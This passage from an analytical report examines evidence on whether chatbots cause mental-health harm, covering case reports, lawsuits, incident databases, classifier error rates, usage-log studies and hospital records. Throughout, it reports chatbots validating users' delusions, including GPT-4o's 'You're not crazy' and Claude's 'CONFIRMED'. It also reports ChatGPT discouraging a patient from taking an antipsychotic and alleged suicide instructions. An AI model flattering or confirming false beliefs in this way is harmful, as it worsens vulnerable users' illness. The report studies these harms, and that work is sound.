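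A known mechanism can also establish cause. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists the case of a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history who became paranoid and began to hallucinate. He had been using sodium bromide in place of table salt, reportedly because a chatbot suggested it. Doctors have long known that bromide poisoning causes such symptoms, so the link between the bromide and his psychosis is secure. The chatbot's role is less certain because the evidence for it depends on a report of what the chatbot wrote.

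Cases in which the conversation itself is the suspected cause are harder to judge. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 26-year-old medical professional who became psychotic for the first time while using ChatGPT. She had depression and anxiety, and took a stimulant for an attention disorder. After a long spell on call with little sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she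 could communicate with her brother.

Her delusions cleared, and she went home after a week. She then resumed using ChatGPT, and three months later the delusions returned. This resembles the case of the rash, except that several other things changed along with her use of the chatbot.

| | Before first admission | In hospital | Before second admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | All-night use | Interrupted | Extensive use |
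| Sleep | Very little | Medication as needed | Very little |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Taking it | Stopped |
| Delusions | Appeared | Cleared | Returned |

Lost sleep and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis, and stopping an antipsychotic can let it return, so the pattern does not show that ChatGPT was the cause. By the second episode she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental, but they conclude from the logs of the first episode that it helped her delusions to form. The case establishes that someone with no history of psychosis can develop it during intense chatbot use, with the chatbot encouraging her beliefs, but not that she would have stayed well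 without the chatbot.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in London of a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. His behaviour had become increasingly disturbed in the week after he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours in six nights and held long conversations with GPT-4o, which told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". Doctors detained him under mental health law, and his care plan specified "no ChatGPT".

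He improved over two weeks, but he was also sleeping, taking an antipsychotic and no longer taking the other drugs. He later stopped the antipsychotic and continued to recover. He did not resume heavy chatbot use, so nobody could see whether his symptoms would return if he did. Shah and Morrin call any contribution from the chatbot speculative and consider the drugs the more likely cause.

The case is stronger evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment than that it can start a psychosis. In the emergency department, the man refused the antipsychotic and cited advice from a chatbot, and the transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking it. He might have refused anyway, as many manic patients do, but the reason he gave matches the advice in the transcript.

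### What chat transcripts add

A chat transcript preserves the exposure word for word, so investigators can see who introduced an idea, how the chatbot responded and whether the user's beliefs had already changed. In the San Francisco case, the patient raised the possibility of an AI version of her brother, and the chatbot then elaborated on it. A drug case report can give the dose and the date, but the doctor has to infer what the drug did inside the patient.

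A complete transcript also contains replies that a newspaper extract might omit. In the London case, ChatGPT told the man not to leave his job without a plan, to get enough sleep and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Overall, it still strongly supported his grandiose beliefs, and even after he reached hospital it played down the possibility that he was manic.

Transcripts may be incomplete. Shah and Morrin note that the man may have asked for supportive answers in a separate chat whose transcript they did not have. Replies also vary between versions and sessions, so investigators cannot reliably repeat the exposure. The main limitation is that a transcript cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. After he recovered, the man gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This shows that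 a better reply was possible, but not that it would have kept him out of hospital.

Collecting more cases helps only if the cases are separate and comparable. Abesadze and colleagues describe their review as an analysis of 35 reported instances, but the 35 are publications, including opinion pieces, a survey of 1,004 students and a review of 36 cases from the press. The same person could appear in several of them, and some describe no patient.

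### How courts treat cause

In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not (a probability above 50%) caused the harm. In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts usually divide this into two issues. General causation is whether the product can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it harmed this person.

Population studies can help with both. If a product triples the rate of an illness among its users, then two-thirds of the users who fall ill would not have done so without it, and a court might infer that any one of them probably fell ill because of it. In general, if RR is the rate among users divided by the rate without the product, the share of users' cases due to the product is

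(RR − 1) / RR,

which exceeds 50% when RR is above 2. A plaintiff can also use evidence about one person, and the suits against chatbot companies rely heavily on chat logs. The product need not be the only cause. Under California's usual test, it is enough for the conduct to have been a substantial factor in the harm, so a company could be liable for the death of someone who was already ill.

Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and encouraged him to act. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his misuse of it. The company claims he told the chatbot that he had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that a higher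 dose of his medication had worsened his depression. It also accuses the family of quoting the chat logs selectively. The logs are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either account. By mid-October 2026, no verdict had been reported in Raine v. OpenAI.

Garcia v. Character Technologies is unlikely to produce a finding on whether a chatbot caused a teenager's suicide. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, but a judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In January 2026, CNN reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. Companies settle for many reasons,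 including cost and publicity, and a settlement does not establish what caused a death.

A court may rule against OpenAI without deciding whether ChatGPT caused the harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and their estates sued separately. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit over Soelberg's death because the suit over Adams's death was already under way in a state court. In April 2026 the judge refused, partly because ChatGPT's roles in the two deaths are separate questions, neither of which he decided.

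The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. The eight states coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, so the complaints are not eight independent findings.

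Allegations can also contain second-hand claims that look like findings. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, is suing OpenAI in one of three cases that the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced on 16 October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that police identified long philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. An official conclusion would be stronger evidence than a plaintiff's claim, but the article's source for this one is the family.

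### Why incident counts are not rates

Two public databases collect reports of such events. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports, which contributors submit from news, industry and academic sources. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to catalogue more than 17,000 incidents from the international press. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives both totals.

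The OECD monitor distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it could occur. Its automatic labels can overstate the evidence. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, concerns a study of Danish psychiatric records. The monitor labels the study an incident, with an AI-generated explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Abesadze and colleagues note in their summary of the study that it could not establish cause. The OECD does warn that information in the monitor does not represent its official views.

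In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show that raw counts can mean little. They searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, they were left with one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

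The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but one entry may describe a single death while another describes thousands of conversations. When a language model estimated how many instances of harm the entries described, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters that promote harm.

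Press selection distorts the counts further. Both databases tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events that appear in English-language news and to miss chronic or diffuse harm. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

exposure × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database.

If use of a chatbot triples and journalists become twice as likely to report any given harm, the number of reported harms rises sixfold even though the chatbot is no more dangerous. If journalists lost interest, the number could also stay flat while the chatbot became more dangerous.

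Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. An analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and what period to cover, then estimates and compares the changes in total harm and in exposure. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. If the data are too weak to tell, the analyst is supposed to report that, as Mengesha and colleagues did when they tried to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

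For chatbots and self-harm, they estimate that the number of relevant American conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimate that a chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33% even though the number rose. They classify the trend as mitigating, with a probability of about 59%.

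This is much more informative than a count of news stories, but the harms they count are bad replies, which are hazards rather than harms. The estimate also has less independent support than the two sets of figures suggest. They calculated the number of bad replies by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's estimates of how often its models responded badly, so dividing by the number of conversations returns OpenAI's percentages, averaged over the year. The result therefore depends on how OpenAI graded its replies and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave similarly.

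### Signal detection

Drug regulators also receive reports without knowing how many people were exposed. Their usual solution is to compare the mix of reports about one product with the mix about others. Suppose a regulator for chatbots has 1,000 reports about one product, of which 30 mention delusions, and 10,000 reports about all other products, of which 50 do. The reporting ratio is

(30 / 1,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6.

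Delusions make up six times as large a share of reports about this product as of reports about other products. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8 to 9.4, so chance is a poor explanation. This signal justifies investigation but does not establish a cause. The calculation uses only people who sent a report, so it does not show that the product's users are six times as likely to become delusional.

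The ratio can be high even when the product is no more dangerous than others. After a newspaper story linking this chatbot to delusions, its users might become six times as likely to report them. People who are already unwell may also prefer this chatbot. And if the 30 reports describe only ten people, because relatives and doctors reported the same cases, removing the 20 duplicates cuts the ratio to about 2.

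The ratio can also be low when the product is dangerous. If a billing error brings in another 9,000 complaints about the same chatbot, delusions fall to 30 of 10,000 reports and the ratio drops to 0.6, although the chatbot is as dangerous as before. And if every chatbot causes delusions at the same rate, comparing one with the rest won't show the harm. Regulators would need reports about other kinds of product, or a base rate from outside the reporting system.

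AI has few comparable reporting systems, so researchers have turned to social media. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to flag 575,000 of 5.7 million Reddit posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, as being about AI harms. They found complaints that expert lists tend to miss, such as grief after a company discontinues an AI companion. In a sample they checked, about 30% of the flagged posts were not about AI harms. Reddit users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers therefore treat the posts as early warnings, not as a measure of how common any harm is.

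### Pooling individual reports

The usefulness of individual reports depends largely on whether anyone analyses them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Staff who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) instead look for side effects that appear unusually often across all reports, and they have discovered several that way. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from patterns in the bank complaints, although academics have found troubling patterns in the same data.

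*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives a method for finding groups that a system harms disproportionately. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. For example, if young women make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but 25% of those who report an unfair refusal, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5.

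They may simply be readier to complain. The method therefore requires an assumption about how far reporting habits differ. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, then

its risk of harm ≥ (β / b) × the average risk.

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If we instead assume the group is twice as ready to report, b is 2 and the same data show no excess risk. The true difference in reporting remains uncertain, but the calculation shows how large it would have to be to explain the pattern.

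Analysts also want to check the data as each report arrives, but repeated checking with an ordinary statistical test would eventually produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and they make the threshold stricter the more groups they check.

They tried this on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and ran the tests on the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. With β set to 2, the tests would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 between 22 February and 28 March, after 34 to 69 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 in May, around the time regulators authorised the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

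This is a strong result from a few dozen reports, though the researchers knew which side effect to look for because doctors' case reports had first raised the suspicion in 2021. The method finds only differences between groups, so it would miss a harm that affects everyone equally. The researchers also applied it to mortgage decisions, where it found groups that earlier work had shown to face discrimination, but they had to assume how rejected applicants would report.

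Pooling reports can reveal some hidden harms because a pattern of discrimination may appear across many reports even if each person suspected only that something went wrong. Pooling cannot help when people notice nothing unusual. It also requires data on the make-up of the exposed population, which for vaccines came from government figures on who had received them. Chatbot companies hold the most direct records of who uses their products and how much.

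## Usage logs, health records and surveys

Counts of lawsuits, news stories and individual reports usually have no denominator. Usage logs, health records and surveys can supply one because they start from a defined group, such as everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week or every patient a hospital treated for mental illness. Most of the rates published so far concern chatbots and mental health, and range from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 100,000, but hardly any two measure the same thing.

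### How software classifies conversations

A popular chatbot has too many conversations for staff to read, and many of them are private, so developers have a language model read them. Staff write a guide that defines each category and its degrees of severity, and the model labels every conversation. Staff can then see how many conversations received each label without reading them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a tool of this kind called Clio to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. A small model first discarded conversations unlikely to matter, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales and described what the user and the chatbot had done. The software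 then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers could learn, without reading any one user's messages, that some users repeatedly asked Claude what to text to a romantic interest.

Using a model to label logged conversations includes people who never complain because they don't see anything wrong, so it can pick up some hidden harms that reports miss. However, it can only detect what appears in the text, and its results depend on how often the model mislabels a conversation.

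### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one category. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

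OpenAI also gave rates per message, which are lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts. The suicide rate per user counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the rate per message also includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking.

OpenAI warned that these initial estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods. Because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. OpenAI also noted that mental distress exists in every society, so some will appear in the conversations of any large service. The estimates include this base rate, so they do not show whether ChatGPT worsened anyone's mental health.

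A weekly rate is also hard to convert into a yearly one. If the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly rate is also 0.07% of users. If entirely different people show them each week, the yearly rate is 52 times as high, about 3.6%. OpenAI did not publish how many of one week's flagged users it had also flagged in earlier weeks, which is needed to tell where the yearly rate falls between these extremes.

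The same announcement reported that an update to GPT-5 had made ChatGPT's replies safer, but the size of the improvement varied with the measure. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the rate of replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines dropped by 65% in real use. On a deliberately difficult test, the share of replies that met the guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, which means 89% fewer failures. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how accurately anyone can grade such replies. None of these results measure how ChatGPT's users fared.

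### Why most flags for a rare condition can be wrong

Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is in a psychotic or manic crisis. A classifier flags 90% of the users in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.9% of the other users unflagged (its specificity). Among a million users, 100 are in crisis, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 people, so only about 8% of its 1,090 flags are correct.

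In general, if a share π of users have the condition,

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

When π is tiny, healthy users outnumber the others so heavily that even a very small error rate among them produces most of the flags. In the following figures, the sensitivity is fixed at 90% and the true rate at 0.01%.

| Specificity | Correct flags per million users | False flags per million users | Share of flags that are correct | Share of users flagged |
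|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1.01% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 0.02% |
| 99.999% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.01% |

At 99.9% specificity, an analyst who reported the share of users flagged would overstate the true rate by a factor of eleven. She could correct for this if she knew the classifier's error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

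Suppose a company's classifier flags 0.07% of users and has 90% sensitivity. With no false positives, the true rate would be about 1 in 1,300. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would be about 1 in 4,500, and with a false-positive rate of 0.07%, there might be no true cases. A difference of less than 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate can therefore determine whether the estimate indicates a substantial problem or none. A small change to the classifier could also be mistaken for a rise or fall in mental illness.

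OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations, and it compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It does not publish its classifier's error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the 0.07% figure for classifier errors.

A company could fairly easily estimate how many of its flags are correct by having clinicians read a few hundred flagged conversations, with suitable privacy protections. Estimating how many cases the classifier misses is much harder. In the example above, the ten missed users are scattered among almost a million unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to read all of those users' conversations to find them. Developers can make this easier by taking more of the sample from conversations the classifier scored as borderline, but that would still overlook cases it scored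 as clearly benign.

### Potential harm in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates of the most serious ratings.

| What the conversation could distort | When the model rates it severe | Severe rate |
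|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. In some severe cases, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude most often agreed with something the user already suspected, and seldom invented the false belief itself. After Claude agreed, the user built on its answer.

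The rates depend heavily on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use. A service that people used mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate with the same model.

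The researchers measured potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user values, what she believed beforehand or what she did next. If a user asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship, for example, the transcript alone usually can't show whether the message expresses what she wants. The researchers compared this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which could lead to harm but often doesn't.

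Some transcripts contained signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and came back to say "it wasn't me". The model flagged signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. It flagged none for value judgments. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never tell the chatbot. That holds only if the model missed more real cases than it wrongly counted, and the researchers could check this part of the method on only a handful of examples.

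The researchers tested the main ratings more thoroughly, by comparing the model's ratings of 50 conversations with a person's. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. This is good agreement for a subjective judgment, but it does not show that a rate as low as 1 in 1,300 is accurate. That rate corresponds to about 1,140 severe cases, or 1% of the 110,233 conversations the larger model read. If the model wrongly rated just 1% of those conversations severe, false positives could account for the entire figure. By the rule of three, ruling out a 1% error rate would take about 300 harmless conversations with none falsely rated severe. The test had only 50 conversations, including many deliberately chosen because they looked severe.

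Errors at the first stage have the opposite effect. In a separate check, the small model discarded 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe for distortion. Some mistakes were also visible in the results. For example, a scale meant to find users who treat Claude as their master also picked up users who wanted Claude to call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

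In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. User ratings would therefore miss this kind of harm, as they missed the sycophancy in OpenAI's update.

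In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude, in how people use it, or in which users leave ratings. For example, if a better model makes fewer mistakes in ordinary tasks, fewer people will rate it for those mistakes, and troubling personal conversations will make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stays the same.

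### What two hospital systems recorded

Health records include a clinician's assessment of the person, which usage logs lack. Two studies have searched health records for harm from chatbots.

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients with mental illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) draws on the records of the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region, which serves about 1.4 million people. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025, according to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026). The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings that ChatGPT suggested, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

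They judged that chatbot use may have harmed 38 of the patients, or about 1 in 1,400 people in the records. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five patients with eating disorders had used a chatbot to fixate on counting calories. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as understanding their symptoms or relieving loneliness.

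Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, carried out a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The records covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers searched for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes to remove accidental matches. That left 73 patients, whom they divided into three groups:

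- 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, which the researchers call AI psychosis.
- 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.
- 17 patients whose use was neutral, such as looking up recipes.

The 28 patients with AI psychosis are 0.013% of the total, or about 1 in 7,700. In 18, the chatbot appeared to have amplified existing symptoms. The researchers identified only three previously healthy patients in whom it seemed to have set off new symptoms.

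The Danish rate is more than five times the Vanderbilt rate, mostly because the Danish figure includes suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and other problems, while the Vanderbilt figure includes only psychosis. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with worsening delusions gives a rate of about 1 in 4,900, and with numbers this small, chance could explain the remaining difference.

Seventeen of the 28 Vanderbilt patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of the neutral group and 29% of those who had delusions about AI without documented chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in the illness may be especially vulnerable. But clinicians may ask more about recent events during a first episode than when a patient with a long history relapses. If so, they would record a chatbot's role more often in first episodes even if it were equally common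 in later ones.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after the release. The excess fits GPT-4o's known sycophancy, but it also fits growth in the number of users and greater awareness among clinicians. Bergson and colleagues state that their design cannot establish cause.

### When clinicians do not ask

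Both studies can find a case only if someone wrote it down. The patient or a relative has to mention the chatbot, or the clinician has to ask. The clinician then has to consider it worth recording and use a word that the researchers searched for. Roughly,

recorded cases = actual cases × share in which the chatbot comes up × share of those in which the clinician records it.

If patients and clinicians discuss the chatbot in one case in five and clinicians record half of those discussions, the records contain a tenth of the cases, and the 28 patients at Vanderbilt would represent 280. If they discuss it in four cases in five and clinicians record nearly all of those discussions, the true number is close to 28. Neither study measured how often the chatbot was discussed or how often clinicians recorded it.

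Counts of chatbot-related harm from Danish health records may be too low, because clinicians there do not routinely ask patients about their use of technology, as Petrova reports. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, reports that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. A note might then read "uses ChatGPT" without recording that the patient had spent a month discussing with it his belief that he had a divine mission.

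The number of patients who used chatbots is also unknown. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, but some of those surveys covered only chatbot users, and there are hardly any estimates for psychiatric patients. If 5% of the Vanderbilt patients had a psychotic disorder and a quarter of those used a chatbot, that would be about 2,700 people. The notes document use by only 45, the 28 with AI psychosis and the 17 neutral users.

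These 45 patients are also a misleading sample. Chatbots had apparently worsened the psychosis of 28 of them (62%), but that is a very poor estimate of the risk to a patient who uses a chatbot. Clinicians have much more reason to record chatbot use that fed a delusion than harmless use, such as asking for a recipe.

Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish research, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the records show only "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that they miss many patients who became worse while using a chatbot. They may also include patients who would have become just as ill without one, because neither study compared chatbot users with similar patients who did not use them. The 38 and the 28 are therefore minimum counts of patients in whom clinicians or researchers suspected harm, and the number chatbots harmed could be higher or lower.

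The choice of hospital can also skew published rates. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Vanderbilt's clinicians began their study after noticing more patients arriving with AI-related delusions. If hospitals search their records only after staff notice such patients, published rates will come mostly from hospitals with unusually many cases or unusually alert staff.

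Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, advises psychiatrists to start asking patients how they use AI. This would improve care and the data, but it would also raise the number of recorded cases even if actual harm stayed the same. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in the Danish records to greater awareness among staff. To track the trend in actual harm, a hospital would have to ask every patient, or a random sample, the same questions and record the answers of those who don't use chatbots as well.

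### Surveys of acquaintances and clinicians

Surveys that ask people about their friends and family may find cases that never reach a hospital. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used this method to estimate how common AI psychosis is, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He surveyed readers of his blog without telling them the subject, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to answer, and received 4,156 responses. The main question was whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends.

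About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases in total. Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 such people, which gives 623,400 people and a rate of about 1 in 8,000. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. But ChatGPT had been public for more than two years. If the cases were spread over two years, the yearly rate would be about 1 in 16,000.

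Alexander checked the method by asking how many people close to the readers were identical twins or were named Michael. The survey gave 0.3% for twins (the true rate is 0.4%) and 1.2% for Michaels (the United States rate is 1.3%). This is good evidence that 150 is about the right number of people. It is weaker evidence for the psychosis estimate, because people know their friends' names but often don't know about their delusions. He accepts this and describes his figure as the rate of psychosis severe enough for friends to notice.

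Readers described 66 cases clearly enough for him to classify. Six did not seem psychotic at all, for example because the person only treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. He divided the other 60 as follows.

| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness before using AI | 19 |
| Had a major risk factor, such as drug use | 19 |
| Had no known risk factor and took up odd ideas but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
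| Had no known risk factor and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group fits the popular idea of a chatbot driving a healthy person mad. It makes up six of the 60 cases, or 10%, so Alexander put the strict rate at about 1 in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, chance alone could put that share anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The classification also depends on what readers knew, and some of the six may have had an earlier illness they never mentioned to their friends.

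Alexander's blog readers are also richer, better educated and more willing to use AI than the public, and he could not tell whether this makes the estimate too high or too low. He defended the estimate only as an order of magnitude, when he knew of no other attempt to measure the condition.

Another approach is to ask the people who would treat such patients. In January 2026 the *New York Times* published *How bad are A.I. delusions? We asked people treating them*, which Bergson and colleagues cite. Clinicians can distinguish psychosis from eccentricity much better than friends can, but a survey of them can easily overstate how common a condition is if those who have seen a case are more likely to reply. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clinicians have seen a case, and that half of those 50 reply but only a tenth of the others do. The survey would get replies from 25 clinicians who have seen a case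 and 95 who have not, so 21% of respondents would report one when the true share is 5%. Several clinicians may also describe the same patient.

A clinician's report of seeing nothing unusual is also weak evidence that a harm is absent. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news. He says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that it never came, and that emergency departments and clinics look very different from the press accounts. At the Vanderbilt rate, a psychiatrist with 500 patients would have a 94% chance of seeing no recorded case in more than three years. Even at ten times that rate, the chance would be about 52%. His observation is good evidence against a large wave, but Vanderbilt did not record one either, finding 24 cases after May 2024, or about one a month across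 the whole medical centre.

### What each figure counts

| Source | What it counts | Among whom | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, found by software | ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400 |
| OpenAI | The same signs | ChatGPT messages | Not stated | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, found by software | ChatGPT users | One week | 0.15%, or 1 in 670 |
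| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs, rated by software | Claude conversations | One week | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Olsen and colleagues | Possible harm of any kind in clinical notes | Psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400 |
| Olsen and colleagues | Worsening delusions in clinical notes | Psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.02%, or 1 in 4,900 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that chatbot use apparently worsened, in clinical notes | Mental health patients | 40 months | 0.013%, or 1 in 7,700 |
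| Alexander | AI psychosis that acquaintances noticed | People close to blog readers | About a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Alexander | The same, with full psychosis and no known risk factor | People close to blog readers | About a year | 1 in 100,000 |

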